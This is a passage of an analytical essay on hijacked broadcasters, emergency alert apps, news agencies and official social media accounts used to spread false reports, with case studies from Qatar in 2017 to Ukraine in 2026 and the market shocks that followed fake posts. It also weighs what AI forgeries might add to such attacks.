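During Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, hackers also interrupted the country's own state broadcaster with footage of women cutting their hair in protest against the compulsory headscarf, while a voice called for public outrage against the regime. The Week's *Iranian state media airs nuclear blast simulation footage, then issues clarification* (2026) mentions other alleged hijacks in which the broadcaster's channels showed messages from foreign leaders.

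The hijackers didn't need forgery to show the protests. State television withholds such pictures, so a hijacker can shock its audience by broadcasting something real. Many viewers distrust the broadcaster, but that didn't make it a less attractive target. It has a national audience, and a hijack embarrasses the government by showing that it can't protect its own signal. Cases like this are weak evidence that trust makes a captured channel valuable.

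In June 2026, Iranian state media broadcast a simulated nuclear explosion, with a mushroom cloud over a city. Many people on Iranian social media assumed hackers were responsible. Some suspected exiled opposition groups, and others suspected countries at war with Iran. The broadcaster denied being hacked and blamed an editing mistake.

If the denial was true, people mistook the channel's own material for an intruder's. The Bayesian model predicts this mistake when a station broadcasts startling news. The same mistake would be much more serious with a genuine warning.

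### Two alert apps in one night

The hijack of Ukraine's Air Alert app is the clearest recent example of a captured channel whose audience acts on its messages. The app, which had 6.6 million active users at the start of 2026, warns people of missiles and drones and can sound even when a phone is on silent. At about 22:48 Kyiv time on Sunday 1 November 2026, it began sending warnings of radiation, a chemical hazard and street fighting.

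According to The Village Україна's *Чому «Повітряна тривога» надсилала фейкові сповіщення про радіаційну та хімічну загрозу* (2026), the developers later explained that the intruders had broken into the interface operators use to send alerts and had not touched the app on people's phones. The warnings were convincing because the real system had produced them, so they had no flaws to find. Antoniuk, who received several in Kyiv, thought they appeared genuine, down to the familiar voice. Even the best voice-cloning software could at most have equalled them.

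They then lost much of that advantage with another message, which was in Russian and began with "Hi!" As Meduza's *Hacked emergency alert apps spread fake nuclear warnings in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) translates it, the message said there was "about to be a nuclear alert across Ukraine" and told people not to worry, because an Oreshnik was on its way. The Oreshnik is a Russian ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The message also linked to the Telegram channel of a previously unknown group, Hitcore Corp, which claimed responsibility.

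A Ukrainian warning service was unlikely to greet its users cheerfully in Russian, so anyone who had been unsure about the radiation alert now had good evidence of a hack. The danger was plausible, though, because the authorities were warning of another large Russian attack in the coming days. Without the joke and the link, people might have believed the false alerts for longer.

#### How fast the correction came

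At 22:58, about ten minutes after the first false alert, the Lviv news site Твоє місто reported a probable hack under the headline *Не волнуйтєсь, лєтіт Орєшнік* (2026). The Air Force said publicly that night that hackers had compromised the app. The false alerts had appeared only "for a short time", according to The Straits Times' *Ukrainian air force says public air raid alert app sent erroneous alerts* (2026). The developers switched off notifications and suspended the service. Regional officials in Lviv recorded that the app was working stably again at 23:57, but the map of incoming threats was still down three days later.

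Although ten minutes is fast for a newsroom correction, it is slow for an air-raid alarm, because people sheltering from a ballistic missile have to move within a few minutes. Anyone who took the first alert seriously would have acted before reading that it was false. If one in a hundred users had gone to a shelter, that would have been 66,000 people. This figure is only illustrative, because users choose which regions they receive alerts for and nobody has published how many received the false ones.

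While notifications were off, the app could not have warned anyone of a real attack. A hijacker who wanted to silence an alarm system might therefore need only a crude false message, because the owner would have to shut the system down in response. That night, the wider warning network kept working, so the app's users could still have heard sirens or seen official messages elsewhere.

#### When one alarm sets off another

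Some sirens and loudspeakers in the Lviv region repeated the false radiation warning. Твоє місто's *Фейкова ядерна тривога і сирени* (2026) explains that most of them belonged to small on-site systems that take their signal directly from the official alert map. When the hackers turned the map red, the loudspeakers responded automatically, much as the alert equipment in La Crosse had responded to a recording.

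The regional administration advised residents to check several official sources, since hackers were very unlikely to compromise all of them at once. It pointed out that the region's main sirens, broadcasters, Telegram channels and app don't share software. The advice is sensible, but someone who saw the alert on a phone and then heard it from a loudspeaker would think that two sources agreed, when both messages came from one break-in.

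#### What people did

There is little evidence about whether people believed the message, and it comes from sources with an interest in the answer. By the next morning Ukrainians were sharing jokes about the attack. Кудрик (2026) collected them in *Орєшнік і радіація* for the television channel 5 Канал, under the line that the Russian hackers had tried to scare everyone and failed. But people who joked about the attack afterwards may still have been frightened at 22:50, and a Ukrainian channel had good reason to present an enemy attack as a failure.

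There is firmer evidence that the attack led some users to delete the app. Rumours spread that hackers had stolen people's locations and that the app contained a virus. According to 24 Канал's *Разработчики приложения "Воздушная тревога" дали подробный комментарий о взломе приложения*, the developers, Ajax Systems and Stfalcon, said the app collects no personal data and called the rumours deliberate manipulation meant to make people delete it. They urged anyone who had already deleted it to reinstall it.

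Nobody has published how many people deleted the app. Even a small number matters, because a person without the app may miss a real warning weeks later. The rumours spread openly, without a hacked channel, and were believable because everyone knew a break-in had just happened. Although the hijack lasted for minutes, it made possible a loss of trust that could last much longer.

#### The attack on the Russian app

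About three hours after the first false Ukrainian alert, at around 2:45 a.m. Moscow time, users of the Russian emergency ministry's app received an alert that nuclear warheads were flying towards the whole country, with instructions to stock three weeks' worth of food and hide in basements. The alert contained swearing and named the P1-SUN, a small Ukrainian drone built to shoot down other drones, as the system carrying the warheads. The Insider reported that the same warning appeared in at least ten regions and on the ministry's channels on Telegram and the Russian messenger Max.

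That last detail made the warning harder to dismiss, despite its wording, because a frightened user who checked the ministry's Telegram channel would have found the same message there. The ministry confirmed the hack but insisted that the main public warning system, with its sirens, text messages and broadcasts, was unaffected and that the app was only a supplementary source. It didn't disclose how many people had received the message, and there is no good evidence of how many believed it. Most recipients were presumably asleep at that hour.

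A group in Kyiv called DC8044 said it had carried out the attack and published technical details. The Insider found no confirmation of who was behind either hack, and the similar messages don't prove a common author, since the second group could have copied the first. In an earlier case, in 2023, the hacker group AnonGhost reportedly used the Israeli app Red Alert to send some of the app's users a fake warning of a nuclear bomb.

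### No clear case of a good deepfake on a captured station

Under the multiplier version, the worst attack would combine a convincing AI forgery with full control of a trusted channel, but none of these cases clearly involved both.

| Case | What the intruder controlled | Was AI used? | Did it pose as genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech weather camera, 2007 | Picture from one camera | No, ordinary computer graphics | Yes |
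| American alert equipment, 2013 | Alert tones, voice and text | No sign of it | In format only |
| Ukraine 24 broadcast, 2022 | Ticker text | No sign of it | Yes |
| Ukraine 24 and Segodnya websites, 2022 | Web pages | Yes, a poor deepfake | Yes |
| Russian radio, June 2023 | All the sound | Probably | Yes |
| Streaming services, December 2023 | Picture and sound | Yes, an invented newsreader | No, it announced the hack |
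| Air Alert app, 2026 | Alerts and map | No sign of it | Yes, until the message in Russian |
| Russian ministry app, 2026 | Alerts and official accounts | No sign of it | Yes, despite the swearing |

The false Putin address comes closest to combining a hijacked broadcast with an AI forgery. The hackers controlled everything the stations' listeners heard, the voice was good enough to pass as his, and the message fit what was happening at the time. If AI produced the voice, this combination has already occurred on radio, without causing any known disaster. It would be harder on television, because the hijacker would also need a convincing picture and enough airtime for viewers to take it in.

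Deepfakes may be absent from these attacks because hijackers don't need them. The Ukrainian alerts reached a huge audience through a genuine official channel without one, as the plain-text version would lead one to expect. But the format of the channel is at least as good an explanation. A ticker displays text and an alert app sends short notifications, so an intruder can't show a video on either. The absence of deepfakes therefore doesn't show that one would have added nothing on the evening news.

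A patient and serious attacker might accomplish more with the same access than the known hijackers did. Hijackers who want credit for an attack have to reveal it eventually, and several of these groups did so immediately. A government that wanted to start a panic would leave out the jokes and the links to its own channel. It would also have to time the broadcast carefully, as whoever was behind the Putin address seems to have done.

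### What the cases leave out

A list of famous hijacks is a bad sample of all hijacks. An intrusion that nobody noticed, or that an engineer stopped before it aired, rarely makes the news. Owners may also keep quiet. Pirates broke into Soviet radio networks fairly often in the 1970s, but the authorities did not publicly acknowledge most of the incidents. If only the spectacular cases become public, captured channels will look more dangerous than they usually are. The list can also understate the danger, because it would never include a false report that everyone continued to believe.

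The cases also have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of trust in the Air Alert app from the effects of its audience size or the war. Officials' reactions don't measure the effect of trust either, because the Air Force had to respond to the hijack no matter how many people believed the alerts.

The biggest gap is in what we know about whether audiences believed the messages. For the eight cases in the table, the public evidence of what people thought or did consists of a few phone calls in Montana, some memes and an unknown number of deleted apps. Researchers have learned more about how people responded to false alarms that officials sent by mistake, such as the 2018 Hawaii missile alert, because they could ask them afterwards.

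Some of the missing evidence on the Ukrainian attack may still exist. Kyiv's metro stations serve as shelters, so comparing the number of people who entered them between 22:48 and 23:00 on 1 November with the numbers on other Sunday nights, with and without real alerts, would give a rough idea of how many people acted. The app stores could supply the number of deletions over the following week. Neither figure would show what people believed, but together they would measure harm better than anything published about the earlier hijacks.

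## Hacked news sites and news agencies

A false article can outlast the break-in, whereas a false broadcast stops when engineers regain control of the hijacked signal. The article appears at the outlet's real web address in the usual layout, so readers can save it, search engines can index it and other journalists can quote it before the staff notice. News agencies are especially useful targets because other outlets reprint their reports. Newspapers rarely recheck these reports, since checking is part of what they pay the agency for, and a falsehood can therefore spread through outlets that nobody has hacked.

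### The false speech in Qatar

Early on 24 May 2017, the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency reported that Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had given a speech to graduating conscripts. He had attended their ceremony, but a government spokesman told Reuters (2017) that he made no speech. The report quoted him as saying he saw "no wisdom in harbouring hostility towards Iran". Al-Bab's *Gulf rumpus as Qatar says report of emir's speech was faked* (2017) adds that he supposedly called relations with Israel good and spoke of tensions with Donald Trump. Days earlier, Trump had met Arab leaders in Riyadh at a summit that blamed Iran for much of the region's trouble, so the remarks looked like a public break with Qatar's neighbours.

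The intruders had prepared for about a month. Qatar's interior ministry, as reported by Gulf Times, said they began looking for weaknesses in the site on 19 April and had the passwords of all the agency's employees by 28 April. Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* explains that these passwords let them post stories just as the journalists did. The ministry counted 45 visits to the site in the 15 minutes before the attack and 41 in the 15 minutes after it began, many of them from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Investigators concluded that someone had been waiting for the story. The ministry put the start of the attack at 00:01, while its *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency* (2017) had given 00:13 as the time the story appeared.

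#### How one text became several sources

The agency's Instagram, Facebook and Google Plus accounts repeated the story. Qatari television then showed the emir at the ceremony while a voiceover and subtitles summarised the agency's report. Qatari officials later said the hackers controlled the agency's social media too, but Al-Bab's *Qatar's hacking claim* (2017) pointed out that staff may have been posting whatever appeared on the website, as usual.

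The Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya presented that television clip as evidence that there had been no hack. The UAE-based Sky News Arabia invited people to watch the emir's speech, although its video never showed him speaking. By then, a viewer in Riyadh could have found the remarks on a website, several social media accounts and at least three television channels, all drawing on the same planted text.

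News outlets can also repeat false stories this way without a hack. That July, Reuters circulated and later withdrew a false story about Qatar's football World Cup from a site that imitated the Swiss edition of The Local.

#### Why the denial did so little

*Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, says the government alerted regional media within 45 minutes and that outlets everywhere except the UAE and Saudi Arabia promptly acknowledged the correction. Other reports support the claim about those two countries. Dawn's *Qatar probes 'shameful' hacking as Gulf split exposed* (2017) found their broadcasters and newspapers still reporting the remarks many hours later. *Sky News Arabia leads 'fake news' campaign targeting Qatar*, from the Qatari-owned outlet The New Arab, said the Saudi and Emirati state news agencies had not taken their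 reports down.

Some of this repetition is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The hackers had also planted a story that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from several Arab countries. Al Arabiya reported Qatar's denial of that story, but its coverage of the remarks attributed to the emir left out Qatar's denial that he had made them.

The ministry said it had contained the attack on Qatar's news agency by 3 a.m., but it did not regain full control until 7 p.m. In the meantime, the false quotations ran along the bottom of a video on the agency's YouTube channel, adding to the confusion.

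The denial was also weak evidence. The remarks were close to Qatar's known positions, and a government embarrassed by its ruler's real remarks might well blame hackers. In *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, a study of the crisis, the media scholar Jones (2019) points out that people often claim to have been hacked and find it hard to prove, so many analysts outside Qatar understandably dismissed the hacking story. A captured channel's owner can usually correct a false message quickly, but the correction helps little if the owner would have denied a true message too.

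### What the hack caused and what it excused

Saudi Arabia and the UAE blocked Al Jazeera and other Qatari news sites the same day. On 5 June they, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations with Qatar. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, and the UAE closed its airspace to Qatari aircraft and gave Qatari residents 14 days to leave. Later that month the four countries issued 13 demands, including that Qatar shut down Al Jazeera. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

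Good Authority's *A plague of Twitter bots is roiling the Middle East* calls this the first recorded cyberattack to provoke a protracted international crisis. The order of events fits that description, but the governments did not mention the emir's alleged speech in their official reasons for cutting ties. The National's *Saudi Arabia statement on severing Qatar ties* reproduces a list of grievances going back to 1995. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE supports statements of Kingdom of Bahrain and Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2017) cites Qatar's alleged support for terrorist groups and its failure to keep a 2014 agreement. That agreement came out of an earlier rift, in which Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors from Doha for eight months.

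The campaign against Qatar also began before the hack. Jones collected tweets from 20 May, four days before the false story, in which automated accounts were spreading a hashtag that called Qatar the bankroller of terror. MPR News' *Arab nations cut ties with Qatar, saying it backs terror* (2017) reports that on 27 May the emir telephoned Iran's president to congratulate him on his re-election. The call was real, and it gave Saudi Arabia a new grievance unrelated to the hack.

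In July, anonymous American intelligence officials said that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the hack the day before it happened, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprinted Washington Post report. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE's ambassador in Washington called the report false, and UAE minister Anwar Gargash also denied it, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017).

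If the officials were right, at least one of the governments that acted on the quotations knew they were fake. Jones distinguishes between a pretext that a government manufactures and one that it seizes on. The hack could have been either, or the UAE could have manufactured the pretext and Saudi Arabia seized on it. Either way, the older dispute would have led to the decision to confront Qatar.

The hack probably caused the immediate media bans, and it may have brought the blockade forward or made it easier to defend at home. It is unknown whether the blockade would have happened without it. The case doesn't show that a few false sentences persuaded four governments to isolate a fifth, so it supports the plain-text version of the claim less strongly than it first appears to.

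The hack also shows that a captured channel can give people who already want a quarrel an official source to cite. An anonymous account quoting the emir would have been of little use to them. Using a state news agency therefore mattered even if the officials who cited it believed none of the story, though it would have mattered much less if nobody had wanted the quarrel.

### Ghostwriter

The security company Mandiant gave the name Ghostwriter to a series of operations that used hacked websites and forged documents to criticise NATO. Foster, Riddell and colleagues (2020), in *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign*, traced the operations to at least March 2017 and found that they mainly targeted Lithuania, Latvia and Poland. In April 2020, for example, intruders posted a forged letter on the website of Poland's War Studies University, in which the university's commandant appeared to urge soldiers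 to resist an American occupation.

LRT's *Russia-aligned hackers conducted anti-NATO fake news campaign in Lithuania* (2020) names the local news site kaunas.kasvyksta.lt as one of the sites the intruders broke into. They sometimes replaced a genuine story with a false one instead of publishing a new article, as SC Magazine's *Spotlight on CMS security after fake news actors compromise media websites* describes. An editor who watches the homepage might not notice a change to an old page. The attackers could then send the link to journalists and officials from email accounts that imitated real senders.

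Because this method uses a site's name without relying on its regular readers, it could help separate the effect of trust from the effect of audience size, which real attacks usually combine. That would require knowing how many people opened the links and what they believed, but Mandiant's work focused on tracing the operations. There is also no general figure for how long the planted articles stayed up. Polish and Lithuanian support for NATO remained high throughout, which rules out a large effect on public opinion but not a small one.

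Some of the material reached a wider audience without anyone hacking a newsroom. The Baltic Word was a fringe English-language website that Mandiant's parent company, FireEye, connected to Ghostwriter. DFRLab's *Kremlin media legitimize Operation Ghostwriter outlet smearing NATO in the Baltic states* (2021) found that Russian-language outlets largely ignored the site in 2019, but that Kremlin media later adapted its stories for their own audiences. Readers of those outlets might trust a claim they would have ignored on the original site.

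Researchers have only partly established who ran Ghostwriter. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter update* linked the campaign to a spying group labelled UNC1151. In the update, which SecurityWeek quotes, the company said that gaps in its evidence, including on the website break-ins, prevented it from attributing the whole campaign to the group. Mandiant later connected UNC1151 to the Belarusian government.

### A false assassination plot and a false call-up

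In spring 2024, intruders published false reports through the national news agencies of the Czech Republic and Poland. At about 11 a.m. on 23 April, a story appeared on České noviny, the public news site of the Czech agency ČTK, claiming that the Czech security service had foiled a plot to kill Slovakia's president-elect, Peter Pellegrini. TASR's *Hackers Hit CTK Web, Release Fake News on Failed Attempt* (2024) reports that the story blamed a Ukrainian diplomat in Prague. A companion article contained an invented statement by the Czech foreign minister about the plot, so readers who checked the site for confirmation would have found some.

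According to ČTK, the intruder broke into an account in the site's publishing system. The false stories appeared in Czech and English and went out as notifications on the site's mobile app. But the intruder did not reach the news service that ČTK sends to other newsrooms, so editors there did not receive the stories as ordinary agency reports.

TASR, the Slovak news agency, was reporting the hack by 13:37, after the Czech newspaper Deník N broke the news. The false stories were therefore online for about two and a half hours at most before other outlets began exposing them. ČTK took them down, though Rozanek noted that archived copies were still available that afternoon. The published accounts of the hack do not mention anyone acting on the story.

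The Slovak Spectator (2024) noticed that the story misspelled the president-elect's name as "Petr Pelligrini". Many foreign readers would probably have missed this clue, since even The Record's *Hackers publish fake story about Ukrainians attempting to assassinate Slovak president* misspelled the surname the same way in a photo caption. The subject was also plausible. Three weeks later, a gunman shot and seriously wounded Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico.

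In Poland, intruders got into the Polish Press Agency's (PAP) own news service. At about 2 p.m. on 31 May, it carried a fake dispatch saying Prime Minister Donald Tusk had announced that Poland would call up 200,000 people from 1 July and send them to Ukraine. PAP withdrew the dispatch within minutes, then withdrew it again when it reappeared about twenty minutes after it first ran. The government denied the story and said that Russia was probably behind it.

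The false call-up dispatch was easy to check, although a national agency's service should be close to ideal for a forgery if the main danger is repetition by other newsrooms. A call-up on that scale is such important news that any editor would look for a government statement, and there was none. The dispatch also named the wrong person, since under Poland's constitution the president orders a mobilisation at the prime minister's request. There were no credible reports of people rushing to leave the country or report for duty. A less dramatic false story might have spread further, because fewer editors would have checked it.

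### Three Ukrainian newsrooms in November 2026

Three days after hackers broke into the Air Alert app, intruders got into the publishing system of the Kyiv Independent, an English-language news site, and a service it uses to send newsletters. The site's own report, *Kyiv Independent hit by suspected Russian cyberattack* (2026), describes this as the first attack of its kind on the site. At 1 a.m. on 4 November, some readers received an email in Russian telling them to take shelter because President Zelensky had launched a nuclear warhead at Kyiv as "proof of friendship" with Vladimir Putin.

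That warning was poorly suited to the outlet's readers. Most of them live in other countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and many presumably can't read Russian. Some may have feared for relatives in Kyiv, but few had any reason to go to a shelter themselves.

The emails that followed, in Russian and English, made false claims about a physical attack on Zelensky, a far more believable story. The hackers sent the first at 2:30 p.m., more than thirteen hours after the warhead email. Ten minutes earlier, the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media had published Горон (2026), *Хакери зламали одну з систем The Kyiv Independent і розіслали читачам лист*, a report on the hack. Anyone who had seen it had good reason to distrust the new emails. The Kyiv Independent's staff had been trying to stop the attack since the night but still hadn't shut the intruders out. PAP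 had the same difficulty when its false dispatch reappeared.

Staff immediately deleted similar messages from the website, but they couldn't delete the emails, which stay in subscribers' inboxes until the subscribers remove them. Subscribers also read a newsletter without the sceptical replies that might appear under a public post.

Hackers attacked the newsletter of Ukrainska Pravda, a leading Ukrainian news site, overnight on 6–7 November. Some subscribers received a false report of a terrorist attack in Kyiv with a link at the end. Ukrainska Pravda denied the report, told readers not to follow the link or pass the message on, and apologised for any alarm. Another Ukrainian news site, Focus, had published the denial by 12:50 p.m. on 7 November. It is not known how many people read the email before the denial or believed it. The overnight timing probably limited the immediate effect, because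 subscribers who first saw the email in the morning could check other news sites and find no sign of an attack.

On 11 November, hackers also attacked Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. *Hackers target Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, replace website with anti-Ukrainian messages* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that they filled its homepage with the word "ZELENET", a crossed-out Ukrainian flag and a link to a Telegram channel. They also renamed its X account and added a pro-Russian slogan. This was more vandalism than forgery, since nobody could have mistaken it for the agency's own reporting. According to EconoTimes' *Cyberattack Defaces Ukraine's Ukrinform Website and Alters Its X Profile* (2026), Ukrinform's director said staff removed the image within minutes, but restoring the site took longer.

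Russia is the obvious suspect in all three attacks, but no one has publicly proved its involvement. The Kyiv Independent based its suspicion on what the messages said. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukrainian news outlet Kyiv Independent hit by suspected Russian cyberattack*, noted that the outlet offered no technical evidence and that there was no confirmed connection with the attack on the alert app. Ukrainska Pravda's statement named no culprit, and Ukrinform's director referred only to "the enemy".

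### Who had reason to act

These cases differ more in what the message said and who could use it than in how much people trusted the channel. The plausibility judgements in the table are rough.

| Case | False message | Plausible? | Time to denial or removal | Who had reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar News Agency, 2017 | Emir praises Iran and Hamas | Very | Denial within 45 minutes, by Qatar's account | Governments already hostile to Qatar |
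| Ghostwriter, from 2017 | Stories and letters against NATO | Varied | No general figure | Few people, at least at once |
| ČTK, April 2024 | Ukrainian plot to kill Pellegrini | Fairly | Exposed within about 2.5 hours | Slovak and Ukrainian officials |
| PAP, May 2024 | 200,000 Poles to go to Ukraine | Hardly | Minutes, but it reappeared | Poles who might be called up |
| Kyiv Independent, 2026 | Zelensky fires a warhead at Kyiv | No | Exposed by 2:20 p.m., 13 hours later | The few readers in Kyiv |
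| Ukrainska Pravda, 2026 | Terrorist attack in Kyiv | Very | Denied by midday | People in Kyiv |
| Ukrinform, 2026 | No false report | Not applicable | Minutes | Nobody |

Only the Qatari story had large known consequences. It was plausible, and its audience had the power to act and already wanted to. The Polish dispatch concerned far more people, but they had no reason to act before 1 July, which left plenty of time for a denial. A quick denial matters more when the audience has to decide at once, as traders did when hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013.

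This pattern suggests that demand for a falsehood matters at least as much as the channel. If a trusted name were enough, the Polish and Czech stories should have had more effect. But seven cases are far too few to measure either factor, and the Qatari attack was also the most carefully prepared, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the attackers' skill from that of the audience's motives.

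### What realistic media might have added

None of these attacks needed a realistic forgery. The closest thing to one was a cheapfake, genuine footage of the emir at the ceremony with a false story attached. The Qatari journalists who narrated the clip may have believed the story, though.

The lack of a recording was nevertheless the weakest part of the Qatari story. Al-Bab noted within days that nobody had produced audio or video of the supposed speech. A convincing deepfake would have supplied that evidence and might have influenced journalists or diplomats who had no side in the quarrel. It would have changed few minds among people who had attended the ceremony or officials who meant to use the story regardless.

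These intruders used no video, although a news site, unlike an alert app, can show it. They could have put a deepfake on České noviny or the Kyiv Independent's website, as others had done with the false Zelensky surrender on Segodnya's site in 2022. Perhaps they thought text was enough, or had only a few minutes and didn't want to spend them on a video. They may also have cared more about embarrassing the newsroom than about convincing anyone.

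Better AI could have improved even the text. A language model would have spelled Pellegrini's name correctly and written to the Kyiv Independent's subscribers in fluent English in the outlet's usual style. AI might also help attackers break in. Ukrinform's director said that attackers increasingly use AI, though neither Moroziuk nor 24 Канал reports how. If the director is right, AI could increase the danger from captured channels by making them easier to capture, even if the false messages stay as simple as they were in 2017.

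A realistic forgery might be most useful to a future attacker after the false story has appeared. Journalists expose such stories partly by telephoning officials or looking for a statement from the person quoted. An attacker who had planted a mobilisation order could answer an editor's call in the cloned voice of the prime minister's spokesman, or release a video in which the prime minister seemed to confirm the order. This would delay the correction, which in most of these cases came before anyone is known to have acted on the story. The attacker would have to intercept or anticipate the checks, and a second newsroom could still expose the story by calling a different official.

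## Measured reactions to false reports

Almost nobody asked the audiences of hijacked stations and news sites what they believed, but there are better records of how people reacted to some other false reports. Share prices show a reaction within seconds. Researchers have also surveyed people who received false reports that trusted channels issued themselves, by mistake or as a stunt.

### Three market shocks

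On 23 April 2013, hackers used the real Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to report falsely that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) traces the effect second by second in Toronto Stock Exchange records. The tweet appeared at 13:07:50. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 13:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that the agency had been hacked, and four seconds later a correspondent in the White House basement said the account seemed hacked. The fund then recovered as quickly as it had fallen.

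Traders reacted much as they might have to a real attack. On the exchange, 489 securities had fallen and 219 had risen by 13:10, with banks tending to fall and mining companies tending to rise.

The fake Pentagon picture of 22 May 2023 came from a much less respectable source. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that it first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted material from the QAnon conspiracy movement. It spread on Twitter through the Russian state broadcaster RT, the financial site ZeroHedge, and two accounts called Bloomberg Feed and Walter Bloomberg, neither of which belongs to Bloomberg News. Bloomberg Feed had a blue tick, which Twitter was by then selling. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) reports that the picture had visible flaws, including grass that faded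 into concrete and windows unlike the Pentagon's. The S&P 500 still dipped about 0.3%, while gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when they are nervous, briefly rose.

In January 2024, hackers took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and posted the false good news that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding Bitcoin. Such funds let people invest in Bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* describes how one of the conspirators used a forged identity card to get control of the phone number linked to the account. Controlling the number was enough to reset the password because, as the SEC (2024) admitted, the account's second login check had been off since the previous July.

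The false post went up at 4:11 p.m. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied it from his own account at 4:26, and a correction appeared on the hacked account at 4:42. Value the Markets' *SEC chair denies a bitcoin ETF has been approved* reports that Bitcoin was at about $46,730 before the post, rose to just under $48,000 after it, and fell to $45,200 after the denial.

| Case | Channel | Medium | Size of move | Time to recovery |
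|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, 2013 | Compromised: the agency's real account | One line of text | Shares down 0.95% | About two minutes after the first denials |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | Mostly open and impersonated accounts | AI-style image with a caption | Shares down about 0.3% | About five minutes after a large account shared it |
| SEC, 2024 | Compromised: the regulator's real account | Short announcement | Bitcoin up 2.7%, then down 5.8% from its peak | Still 1.2% below its starting price two hours later |

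The timing of the Pentagon case is approximate. Futurism reports that Walter Bloomberg shared the claim at 10:06 a.m., and Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports that the index was positive again by 10:11. Anadolu also gives a smaller fall, 0.15%, perhaps because it measured from a different starting point.

The reports in the table differed in content as well as channel, which weakens the table's apparent support for the channel-first version. A single sentence from a real account moved shares about three times as much as a picture from dubious ones, but an injured president is also worse news than smoke near an office building. Bitcoin's price swings more than the S&P 500 on an ordinary day, so its larger move doesn't show that the SEC's name was more persuasive than AP's.

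Traders may also have changed. Carrier Management (2013) reports that firms scanning Twitter for key words picked up the AP tweet almost at once. Ten years later, some of them may have learned to wait for confirmation. DW quotes one specialist who thought the slower algorithms most hedge funds use would have ignored a dip as short as the one in the Pentagon case. Like the famous hijacks, these three cases are a selective sample, because a hacked account that moved no prices would not have been included.

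### What a price reveals about belief

A price doesn't measure belief directly. If traders set prices by weighing up what might happen, a report should move the price by roughly this amount:

price change = change in average belief × price change if the event were certain

On the first day of trading after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the S&P 500 fell by about 5%. If traders expected a similar fall from a real attack in 2013 or 2023, the AP tweet raised their average belief that an attack had happened by about 19 percentage points, and the Pentagon picture raised it by about 6. Both increases are well short of conviction. The estimates are very rough, because nobody knows what fall traders expected and the denials interrupted the decline. Some traders may have sold without believing the report, because they expected other people's computers to sell.

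Bitcoin rose only modestly after the false SEC post, which is compatible with nearly everyone having believed it. Traders already expected the SEC to approve the bitcoin funds within days, and it did so the day after the post. If they had put the chance of approval at 90% and the post made them certain, the price would have risen only enough to reflect the remaining ten percentage points.

Why people reacted is harder to establish than how fast they did. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), a mathematical study of how opinions affect prices, argues that AP's authority and its verification tick led investors to trust the tweet without checking it. That is a reasonable guess, but the study uses the crash to motivate a model and doesn't test the explanation. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites work by Zhao and collaborators, who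 found Twitter users asking within 60 seconds whether the report was true. These users were probably not the people who were selling, and algorithms did some of the selling. Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford warn in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that trading firms keep their algorithms secret, which makes it difficult to trace cause and effect.

A newsletter editor told Marcelo that many market moves like the one that followed the Pentagon picture come from programs that turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Such a program would react to the words "large explosion near the Pentagon" and ignore the photograph, so a more realistic picture would have made no difference to it. The picture may still have mattered earlier, by persuading people to repost the claim.

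### The tariff rumour

The strongest market evidence against the channel view is a rumour from 7 April 2025, which involved no hack and no AI. Share prices had dropped sharply since President Trump announced new tariffs the week before. Shortly after 10 a.m., a post on X claimed that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause. Fortune (2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the White House called the story fake news. Michigan Public (2025) cites a Dow Jones Market Data figure of $2.4 trillion for the swing in market value in ten minutes.

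Walter Bloomberg, one of the accounts that had spread the Pentagon picture, posted the claim about a minute after it first appeared. The account had more than 850,000 followers by then and, despite its name, has no connection with Bloomberg News. Trusted outlets then repeated the claim. The financial television channel CNBC mentioned it on air and put it in a graphic, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. But according to an NBC News report carried by Axios, CNBC brought up the claim at about 10:14 to explain why shares were already moving. The outlets therefore amplified a rally that an unverified post had apparently started.

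Two days later Trump actually announced a 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose by about 9.5%. The rumour therefore produced roughly three-quarters of the reaction to the real announcement. By a similar comparison, the tweet from AP's own account produced about a fifth of the reaction to a real attack. The comparison is loose, partly because the rumour had ten minutes to take effect and the AP tweet had two. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a forger needs a captured channel to move a market.

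The rumour's audience badly wanted it to be true and had good reason to think it might be. A Fox News interviewer had asked Hassett about a pause that morning. The demand view predicts this result better than any version of the channel view.

### When a trusted broadcaster deceives its own audience

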